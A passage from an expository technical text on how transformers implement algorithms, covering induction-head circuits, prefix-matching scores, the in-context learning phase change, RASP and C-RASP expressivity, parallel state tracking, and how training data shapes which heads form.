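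All the scores can be written as one matrix product. Let $E$ be the matrix whose five rows are the token vectors, and let $P$ be the attention matrix of the previous-token head, with ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $PE$ are then the previous-token slots, and the induction head's scores are

$$S=\beta\,E\,(PE)^{\top}=\beta\,(EE^{\top})\,P^{\top}.$$

The matrix $EE^{\top}$ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token. Its last row is $(0,1,0,0,1)$ because "b" is at positions 2 and 5. Multiplying by $P^{\top}$ moves every column one place to the right, which turns that row into $(0,0,1,0,0)$. This shift makes the head attend to the token after the earlier "b" instead of to that "b" itself.

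In a real model, the slots are directions in the residual stream. The corresponding table of match scores is

$$M=W_E^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,W_O'W_V'\,W_E,$$

where $W_E$ turns a one-hot token into its stream vector, the primed matrices belong to the previous-token head and the others to the induction head. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement "K-composition", because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. The rule requires $M$ to have large entries on its diagonal, where a token meets itself. It doesn't require an entry for any particular pair such as "Ada Gigamuru". The same two heads cover every pair.

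### Why the circuit needs two layers

A head computes each attention score from the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, each vector contains only the token at that position and the position itself. The texts "a b c a b" and "b a c a b" both have "c" at position 3 and "b" at the end, so when a first-layer head attends from the end, it must give position 3 the same score in both texts, even though "c" follows "b" only in the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly explains that two layers are needed because the token to be copied and the second occurrence of the repeated token initially share no information. The study used a minimal model with one head in each of two layers and no feed-forward layers, which it found neither necessary nor useful for the task.

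Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a model with only one layer would have to be very wide to carry out the copying rule. In their argument, Alice has $k$ secret bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. Together they define a text of $k$ pairs followed by a question mark. The first token in each pair is a question mark if Bob wants that pair's bit and a 0 otherwise. The second token is one of Alice's bits. After the final question mark, a model that follows the copying rule must predict the bit Bob wants.

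In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted average over positions. Alice can sum the contributions from her positions without knowing Bob's choice, because they depend only on her bits and the final question mark. She sends the sums to Bob, who adds the contributions from his positions and reads off the answer. The same message would let him recover any of the $k$ bits, so it must be at least $k$ bits long. Its length is proportional to the number of heads times the dimension of their vectors times the bits of precision per number, so this product must grow in proportion to the length of the text.

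The argument fails for two layers, because the first layer can copy Bob's marks into the vectors at Alice's positions. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough when the rule must match several preceding tokens instead of one.

### Testing the rule on random tokens

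In ordinary text, a head can attend to the right word without following the copying rule. It might attend to any earlier word that would be plausible next, and in a story about the Dursleys, "Dursley" is plausible after every "Mrs". To rule this out, researchers draw $s$ tokens $r_1,\dots,r_s$ at random from the vocabulary and then repeat them in the same order. Word pairs learned in training don't help predict random tokens, so the first half is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second half by copying from the first.

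The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the token it should copy. In the form that Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use, it is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\,i+1}.$$

At position $s+i$ the current token is $r_i$. Its earlier copy is at position $i$, so the token to copy is at position $i+1$. In the text "a b c a b", $s=3$ and the score is the average of $A_{4,2}$ and $A_{5,3}$. For the head worked through above, these are 0.980 and 0.974, so its score is 0.977. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses 50 random tokens, or fewer when a model can read only short texts.

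Real heads come close to this ideal. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores from 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) finds 13 to 15 heads that score above 0.3 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. Such models formed only four induction heads and copied better when they had a separate component that copies explicitly, which suggests that the missing heads would mostly have done copying work.

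The score measures only where a head attends. A head could attend to the right token and then write something unrelated, so Aoyama and colleagues also measure how much a head's output raises the right token's score. They found that the two measures agree closely.

### From two-layer models to the phase change

Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in December 2021. In their two-layer model, most second-layer heads still worked like the skip-trigram tables of one-layer models. A few used the output of a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next.

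The researchers then gave the model random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still found the right places. They also checked the weights for positive eigenvalues, which a matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have. The theory predicts positive eigenvalues both in the match table $M$ and in the table of what each head copies, and all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. Nobody had set these weights by hand, so this is evidence for Training rather than just Expression.

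Elhage and colleagues later found a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit was a simplification even in this first example.

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They followed 34 models through training, the smallest with one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which is positive if the extra context helps.

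In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change.

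The coincidence in time was one of six lines of evidence.

| Evidence | Models | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same period | All sizes above one layer | Correlation |
| An architecture that makes induction easier brings in-context learning forward | One and two layers | Intervention |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Small models, up to six layers | Causal |
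| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Up to 13 billion weights | Examples |
| The weights explain how the heads copy | In detail only in small attention-only models | Mechanism |
| Small and large models behave alike on all the measures | Large models | Analogy |

For the architectural intervention, Olsson and colleagues replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

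$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "c" can now contain "b" without a previous-token head. As the theory predicts, in-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The second layer is therefore necessary only because a head in the standard design has no other way to combine neighbouring tokens in a key.

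The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. Olsson and colleagues deleted the output of one head at a time and measured the loss again, in more than 50,000 runs. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the removals clearly showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but the researchers considered the evidence that these heads account for most of it only suggestive. They did no removals in their largest models, so the causal claim about those models rested on correlation and analogy.

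Later experiments partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The two smaller models then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence for Dependence, at least on sequences designed to reward copying.

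Attention does not carry out copying alone. *Reading Without a Reader* removed only the best induction head from each model. This significantly reduced copying in three models, but had weak or no significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head.

The link between these heads and in-context learning in general is weaker than their link to copying, because the measure of in-context learning also counts copying. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, using only texts where copying could predict neither token, an ordinary model showed no sudden jump. Much of the rise during the phase change was therefore copying. Other heads, called function vector heads, seem to matter more for tasks such as naming a country's capital after a few examples.

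### From exact counting to smoothing

The induction head compares vectors, so it can find a partial match, whereas a program that searches a list either finds an item or doesn't. The softmax also gives every position at least a little weight.

With one-hot vectors, the head worked through above gives every match the same weight, no matter how recent. If "b" had come before "c" twice and before "a" once, then with a very large $\beta$ the head would predict "c" with probability 2/3 and "a" with probability 1/3. These are the proportions in which each token has followed "b" so far, so the head would act as the simplest kind of n-gram model (a model that predicts from counts of short token sequences).

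D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, work out what happens when $\beta$ is not so large. Let $K_0(m)$ be the number of times token $m$ occurs in the text, leaving out the first position, which has no predecessor. Let $K_1(m)$ be the number of times $m$ occurs directly after a copy of the current token. $K_0$ and $K_1$ without the bracket are the totals over all tokens. For a head that matches on one token, the predicted probability of $m$ is

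$$p(m)=\frac{\gamma K_1(m)+K_0(m)}{\gamma K_1+K_0},\qquad \gamma=e^{\beta}-1.$$

The prediction combines two estimates, one based on which tokens followed the current token and the other on how common each token is overall. The first estimate has weight $\gamma K_1/(\gamma K_1+K_0)$.

In the text "c a b c c c b c a", for example, the current token "a" has occurred once before, followed by "b", so $K_1(b)=1$ and $K_1=1$. From the second position on, "a" occurs twice, "b" twice and "c" four times, so $K_0=8$.

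| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $p(a)$ | $p(b)$ | $p(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

With $\beta=0$ the head ignores the current token, and with $\beta=10$ it gives "b" a probability close to 1 from a single observation. The middle row is often a more sensible prediction, because one occurrence of "a b" is weak evidence that "b" always follows "a". N-gram models have the same problem. Long contexts are informative but rare, and pure counting gives a probability of zero to anything not yet seen. Designers of these models addressed this with smoothing, which mixes in estimates from shorter contexts.

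Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the classical version, fixes the mixing weights in advance, whereas the induction head's weights depend on the text. In the middle row, the two estimates have equal weight. If "a" had come before four of the eight tokens, its continuations would have a weight of 0.8. If the current token were new, $K_1$ would be 0 and the head would use only the overall frequencies, with no separate rule for this case.

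The same calculation extends to longer contexts if the first layer has one head for each step back. The induction head can then compare the last two tokens, or the last ten, with those before every earlier position. If $\beta$ is the same for every step back, each matching token multiplies the position's weight by $e^{\beta}$. Partial matches therefore also raise the weight, even if the matching tokens aren't adjacent.

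A special token at the start of the text adds another kind of smoothing. If the head gives it a fixed weight and its vector is an even mixture of all tokens, it adds the same amount to every token's count. In the middle row, the exponentials add up to 16. A start token with an exponential of 6 would add 2 to each of the three tokens' counts, lowering the probability of "b" from 10/16 to 12/22, or about 0.55.

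D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on artificial sequences in which the next of five tokens depended on the previous two. A model with hand-set weights and $\beta=100$ counted exact matches and predicted badly on short sequences. Trained models blended contexts and used the start token, when there was one, as the theory predicted. In one setting, pairs of tokens with the same last token tended to have similar continuations, as they might in real text. In that setting, a hand-built model with two adjustable numbers did as well as fully trained transformers, including a standard one with a feed-forward layer. The trained models also gave a match on the most recent token more weight than a match on the token before it, which suits such data. The theory is exact only for a simplified architecture, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not test natural text.

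Learned vectors allow another kind of partial match, between tokens that are similar but not identical. In an ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, the tokens for "National" with and without a leading space have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. If two tokens in the five-token example overlapped this much, the near match would score 4.2 instead of 5. It would get 45% as much attention weight as an exact match and 67 times as much as an unrelated token.

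In larger models, the similarity can be more abstract. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" because its query-key circuit compares the words' vowel sounds. Its output-value circuit then copies the line break literally, as other induction heads do.

### How well the rule describes real heads

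The case for calling this circuit a rule is strong, because one sentence describes what it does, it works on pairs of tokens that never occurred in training, and removing it damages the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Models can also implement the same rule in different ways. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 contains a second version, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one. At the final "b" in "a b c a b", the earlier head would pass on position 2 and the induction head would attend to position 3.

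The one-sentence description is incomplete. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the first head's contribution to the loss, but an exact copying pattern preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution. Letting the induction head also match on two tokens added another 10 percentage points.

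*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the textbook account more strictly, with a worse result. The researchers replaced everything the account treats as irrelevant with information from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the model would predict as well as before. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and keeping the original text only for what the account treats as relevant recovered just 35% of that difference.

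When the researchers tested the parts of the explanation separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. The real heads also used the last three tokens and several other first-layer heads, including some that attend to all copies of the current token. Revised explanations that included these details recovered between 86% and 91%.

These results suggest that "find the current token and copy what followed" is an incomplete description of the heads, but they don't show that the circuit is a lookup table. A better description would be "weight each earlier continuation by how well its context matches the present one". This rule is still short and still covers tokens that the model has never seen together. For simplified models, the smoothing formula expresses it exactly.

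Separate tests are needed to tell whether a given head follows even this broader rule over its whole range. Luger and colleagues describe a non-induction head that links the two tokens Haiku 3.5 splits a year into, such as "1" and "776". Examples suggested that it covered all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried every year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

A circuit can carry out a copying algorithm correctly and still be only a heuristic for predicting text. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

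## Which procedures attention can express, and in what form

Researchers have tested the Expression premise beyond the copying rule by asking which programs the parts of a transformer can run, how many layers each program needs, and whether trained models run it in the form a person would write.

### RASP, a programming language for attention

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes RASP, a small programming language in which every operation corresponds to part of a transformer. A RASP program works on whole sequences, starting with the input tokens and their positions, numbered from 0. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, correspond to feed-forward layers. `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, as a query-key circuit does. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions.

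This program reverses its input:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the length is 3, so position 0 looks for the position numbered 3 − 0 − 1 = 2.

| Position | Position it looks for | Weights on "h", "e", "y" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | y |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | e |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | h |

The program needs two attention layers because finding the length takes a separate layer. In that layer, a head attends equally to all three positions and reads a 1 at the first and a 0 at the others. The result is 1/3, which a feed-forward layer can invert to 3. Position 0 also has to attend to later positions, which language models can't do, so a language model could reverse a word only by writing the reversed version after it.

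The program for counting how often each token occurs is just as short. For each position, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks every position with the same token, and counting those marks gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello".

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input. Weiss and colleagues still wrote RASP programs for sorting a sequence and for checking whether several kinds of brackets nest correctly. A later tool, *Tracr* (2023), compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Transformers can therefore express a fair range of procedures, although RASP understates the resources some of them need. It allows any elementwise function without counting the resources needed to compute it, while a real feed-forward layer might have to be very wide to do so.

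Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer on a harder counting task, both to give correct answers and to match the attention patterns of their program. It reached 99.9% accuracy with similar patterns. A transformer can therefore learn such a program by gradient descent when the training signal includes the program's intermediate steps. Next-token prediction doesn't supply those steps.

### Models trained to be read as code

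Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted the transformer so that whatever it learned could be written as code, and gave it no program to imitate. Its residual stream holds a set of named variables, each in a separate slot. Every head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, attends to a single position, and writes the result to a new slot. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities of these choices during training. Afterwards, the researchers keep the most probable choices and convert the model into a Python program with the same behaviour.

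On a small copying task, the model had to read a sequence such as "a1b2b2a" and give the number that had followed the final letter earlier in the sequence (here, 1). With one head in each of two layers, it got every test case right, and its printed code is readable, showing a previous-token head followed by an induction head. But the code lists each case separately, partly because the format stores every comparison as a table. Each letter has its own line for matching. Position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on up to position 10, where the longest training input ends, so the program has no rule for an eleventh position.

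The models exceeded 99% accuracy on five of the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had programmed by hand, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. They were least accurate at listing tokens by frequency, at 76%, and their accuracy fell on longer inputs. One model learned to sort with a program of about 300 lines, made up of heuristics. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling most of the later ones. The handwritten sorting program needs only two layers with one head each.

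Friedman and colleagues show that training can find programs in this format, but also that a model can be readable as code without implementing the general algorithm. Their restricted models are harder to train than ordinary ones, so the 300 lines may reflect the training method as much as they reflect attention.

### Counting programs and longer inputs

A natural way to test whether a model has learned a general procedure is to give it inputs longer than any in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) was an early attempt to predict when transformers would pass this test. It proposed that they handle longer inputs on tasks that can be solved by short programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. But RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lay outside it.

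*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines a stricter language, C-RASP. Its programs can test which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions where some condition holds, compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Counting suits attention well because a head that attends equally to every position so far computes the fraction that meet a condition. Comparing two of these fractions is the same as comparing the counts, since both are fractions of the same total.

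A C-RASP program for checking brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It then counts the positions where the closing ones are ahead. The brackets match if the first two counts are equal at the end and the third is zero. The text "())(" fails the second test:

| Position | Symbol | Opening so far | Closing so far | Positions with closing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | 0 |
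| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last column counts positions that satisfy a comparison between other counts, so the program has depth two. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that C-RASP programs of depth $k$ recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers with $k$ layers. The proof covers transformers that have no position vectors and that round all numbers to a fixed precision, except inside the attention average.

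One test of depth used strings made of alternating blocks, such as "aaabbaab", which has four. In theory, a model with $k$ layers can learn to predict strings of up to $k+2$ blocks. Two-layer models predicted only 51% of five-block strings without error, while three-layer models predicted all of them. Deep models fit the theory less well. With ten layers, accuracy on twelve-block strings was 62%, although ten layers should be enough for perfect accuracy.

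Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain why having a C-RASP program for a task should help a transformer generalise to longer inputs. They extend C-RASP to let programs also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions. Their proof concerns an idealised learner that chooses the simplest model, by a particular measure, that fits all inputs up to length $n/2$. If one program solves the task at every length, the learner never needs a model more complex than that program, and only finitely many algorithms are that simple. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

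The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The models generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that have a C-RASP program, and failed on the four that provably have none. The theory also correctly predicted that the models would succeed at copying strings in which no symbol repeats, which an induction head can do, and fail at copying strings with repeats.

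Arbitrary copying fails because the program has too little information about position. If "b" appears in ten places, each followed by a different symbol, finding the earlier copies of "b" doesn't determine which one to continue from. The extended C-RASP also has no program for adding long numbers or for parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The answer to a parity question changes with every additional 1, not at a threshold as the result of comparing counts does.

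These predictions are unusually successful, but they cover only small models trained on one task at a time, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP programs in general, although one can for a restricted class.

### Many steps in a few layers

Tracking a changing situation seems to need one step per change. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC and a text describes four moves: swap the first two cups, swap the last two, then repeat both swaps in the same order. Following the moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB.

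A transformer can't follow a long series of cup moves one at a time, because only its layers run one after another. A model with 32 layers has 32 rounds in which one result can feed into the next, however many moves the text contains. But the moves can be combined before they are applied to the cups. With three cups, swapping the first two and then the last two has the same effect as moving the first cup to the end.

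| Round | One move at a time | In a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | Moves 1 and 2 together: first cup to the end. Moves 3 and 4 together: first cup to the end |
| 2 | BCA | All four together: last cup to the front, which turns ABC into CAB |
| 3 | CBA | |
| 4 | CAB | |

The tree reaches the same answer in two rounds without using the order after the third move, CBA. Eight moves take three rounds and 1,024 moves take ten, because each round doubles the number of moves each combination covers. This works because the grouping of moves doesn't matter as long as their order stays the same. In a transformer, attention can fetch the combined move from one, two, four or eight positions back, and a feed-forward layer can merge it with the one at the current position.

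In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove that this method works for every automaton with a finite number of states. They use "shortcut" to mean any solution with far fewer layers than steps. Their shortcuts are exact at the length they are built for, whereas the term usually refers to solutions that fail where the general rule would succeed.

Some tasks need even less depth. Two layers can track the position of a walker who steps left or right in a corridor and stays put when a wall is in the way. They do this by finding the walker's most recent contact with a wall, which works however long the walk is. One layer is enough for parity. A head measures the proportion of 1s, and the feed-forward layer converts the count into "odd" or "even". But the feed-forward layer has to change its answer each time the count goes up by one, so it must get wider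 as the text gets longer. It is in effect a table of counts, which would explain why a parity model trained on 50 symbols fails on 150.

For other tasks the tree is probably the best that attention can do. Under widely held assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers can track every reshuffling of five objects over texts of any length. The same holds for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that both tasks become possible if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. One version of their construction runs any finite automaton on $n$ tokens with

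$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for about 262,000. The paper gives somewhat higher figures, 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding. For a model of ordinary depth, the theoretical limit therefore matters for some texts and hardly at all for others.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on reshufflings of five objects. Each doubling of the length a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Widening the vectors helped far less, and in six-layer models, doubling their width added only about seven tokens to that length.

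A model can also get around the limit by writing intermediate steps. If it writes down the order of the cups after every move, each new token passes through all the layers again. The next order then depends only on the last one written and the next move, so a few layers are enough at each step. However, the number of written steps must grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length for the model to solve these problems, so in this sense adding layers is more efficient than adding written steps.

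Writing down intermediate results can extend what a trained transformer can compute, as parity shows. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, study a model with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. They prove that gradient descent trains it to decide whether the first and last symbols of a sequence are the same. Comparing two bits also gives their parity, so the model can find the parity of a whole sequence by repeatedly comparing the running result with the next bit. Once it could write down intermediate results, the trained model solved parity this way with no further training.

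### The solutions that trained models find

The tree proves that a parallel solution exists, but training could still find something else. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many automata and found that they usually learned accurate parallel solutions, which failed on longer inputs. Models trained to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent positions, learned the step-by-step method instead.

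Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the tree inside language models. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already pretrained on ordinary text, to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 moves. They changed the first move, which changed the final order, and then restored the original vectors for the first part of the text, one layer at a time. If the original answer returned, the model still needed information from that part of the text at that layer.

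In many models, the part they still needed grew exponentially with depth, as expected if they used the tree. If they had worked step by step, it would have grown by one position per layer. The share of positions where simple classifiers could read the current order from the vectors also rose roughly exponentially with depth. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the rest in a tree-like way. Some of their early heads attended mainly to moves that consist of an odd number of swaps.

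Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation in any model. For long sequences this was inevitable, because a 12-layer model can't take 100 steps one layer at a time. A more informative result is that the same architecture could learn either of the two parallel methods, depending only on the order of its training data. Models that used the plain tree tended to work on longer sequences, but both kinds became much less accurate not far beyond the training length. A model that uses the tree must show the matching pattern in the tests, but showing that pattern doesn't prove that it uses the tree. The study also leaves open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

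If training translates the procedures in text into weights, it needn't preserve their steps. Given a sequence of moves, a model can predict the outcome exactly without representing most of the intermediate states. Failure to find the familiar steps, as in the room-search study by Eberle and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that a model has no algorithm. Finding the final state in a model's vectors is equally weak evidence that the model simulated the process that led to it.

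### Attention as approximate inference

Attention can also change the form of a procedure for handling uncertainty. For example, a hidden Markov model might have three unseen states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the resulting state's letter as a token with probability 0.6, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.2. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every token.

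The three probabilities add up to 1, so each set of them is a point in a triangle. For processes of this kind, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on the tokens alone arrange their vectors in the same pattern, and that a linear map recovers the observer's probabilities from the residual stream. A network needs this information to predict well, but the theory doesn't imply that the network will store it in a form that a linear map can read.

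The exact update poses the same difficulty as the cups, because each new belief depends on the previous one. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one attention layer can do instead. Each earlier position can contribute only what its own token reveals, without taking the other tokens into account. If $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ the token at position $s$, the best approximation of this kind is

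$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\bigl[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\bigr].$$

For the text "a b", the sum works out as follows.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correction for "a", one step back | +0.147 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Correction for "b", the current token | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.133 |
| Approximate belief | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Exact belief | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

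A token's correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back, because the hidden state has had more chances to change. In general the factor is $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention in trained one-layer models fell with distance by this factor and hardly depended on the tokens, while the output-value circuit supplied the correction for each token. After the attention layer, the vectors formed the fractal that the approximate formula predicts. The feed-forward layer then transformed it into the exact fractal.

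The theory also predicts when one head isn't enough. If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the process usually leaves its state, so an "a" one step back is evidence against state A now. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did worse on such data. Models with two heads learned to write corrections in opposite directions, which together produced the alternating signs.

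This is strong evidence that the data and the architecture jointly determine the form of a learned procedure. However, the setting is very simple, and the predictions became less accurate when tokens revealed much more about the state. Simplex (2025), the research group behind this work, describes two further results in a progress report. First, when the training data mixed several sources and a model had to infer both the source and its hidden state, transformers showed signs of a sudden change in the loss, like the one that accompanies induction heads. Recurrent networks without attention showed the same signs. Second, some networks were trained on processes that an ordinary hidden Markov model could generate only with infinitely many states. These networks represented a smaller description that uses mathematics related to quantum theory.

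Even with long training, the match with the ideal observer may stay approximate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on a three-state process for 10 million steps. The error in reading the ideal beliefs from their vectors fell smoothly along with the prediction loss, both roughly as power laws, though the study establishes only a correlation. In a single run ten times as long, the error in the beliefs eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a nearby representation it could produce, since a finite transformer can't express the exact beliefs.

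## How changes to the training text change the heads that form

Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same stretch of training, but the timing doesn't show what in the text produced them. To find out, researchers have to change the text, train again and see which heads form. If transformers learn the algorithms implicit in their training text, heads that copy should form when copying lowers the prediction loss, and late or not at all when it doesn't.

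### Clustered repetition and rare items

An early experiment used pictures instead of words. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also occurred three times among the first eight, so the model could also get the right label from the context.

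Two tests separated the methods. One used characters the model had never seen and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the model could learn the labels only from the context. In the other, the ninth character was familiar but absent from the context, so the model had to rely on an association stored during training (in-weights learning).

Models trained on more bursty sequences did better on unseen characters and worse on stored labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. The effect of adding characters makes sense in terms of description length, since more characters lengthen a table of labels but not a copying rule. But some models that used the context early in training later shifted towards stored labels.

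When all characters were equally common, models acquired one ability at the expense of the other. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word with rank $x$ has a frequency proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. When Chan and colleagues gave the characters this distribution, models trained with $\alpha=1$ had both abilities. They stored labels for the ten most common characters and could still use the context for new ones. The best value of $\alpha$ may differ in other training setups.

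Recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on unseen characters. But an LSTM did better than transformers on the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues, so the advantage of attention depends on the task. Chan and colleagues scored only the final label of each sequence and did not examine individual heads, so their experiment links the statistics of the data to an ability but not to a mechanism.

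### Removing parallel phrases from real text

Ordinary documents often contain phrases that share a template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013", though they seldom contain rows of worked examples like those in a prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such pairs of phrases teaches models to use examples in a prompt.

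They found the pairs by taking a gradient step on earlier phrases and checking whether the last token of a later phrase became more probable. If $c$ is the later phrase without its last token $x$, and the step changes the weights from $w$ to $w'$, the strength of the pair is

$$\log p_{w'}(x\mid c)-\log p_{w}(x\mid c).$$

The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the strongest pairs with a random token. They continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. They then tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt.

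| Tokens replaced with noise | Average fall in accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, outside parallel phrases | 17.5% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, except those that repeat a token pair | 37.9% |
| Ends of all parallel phrases | 51.1% |

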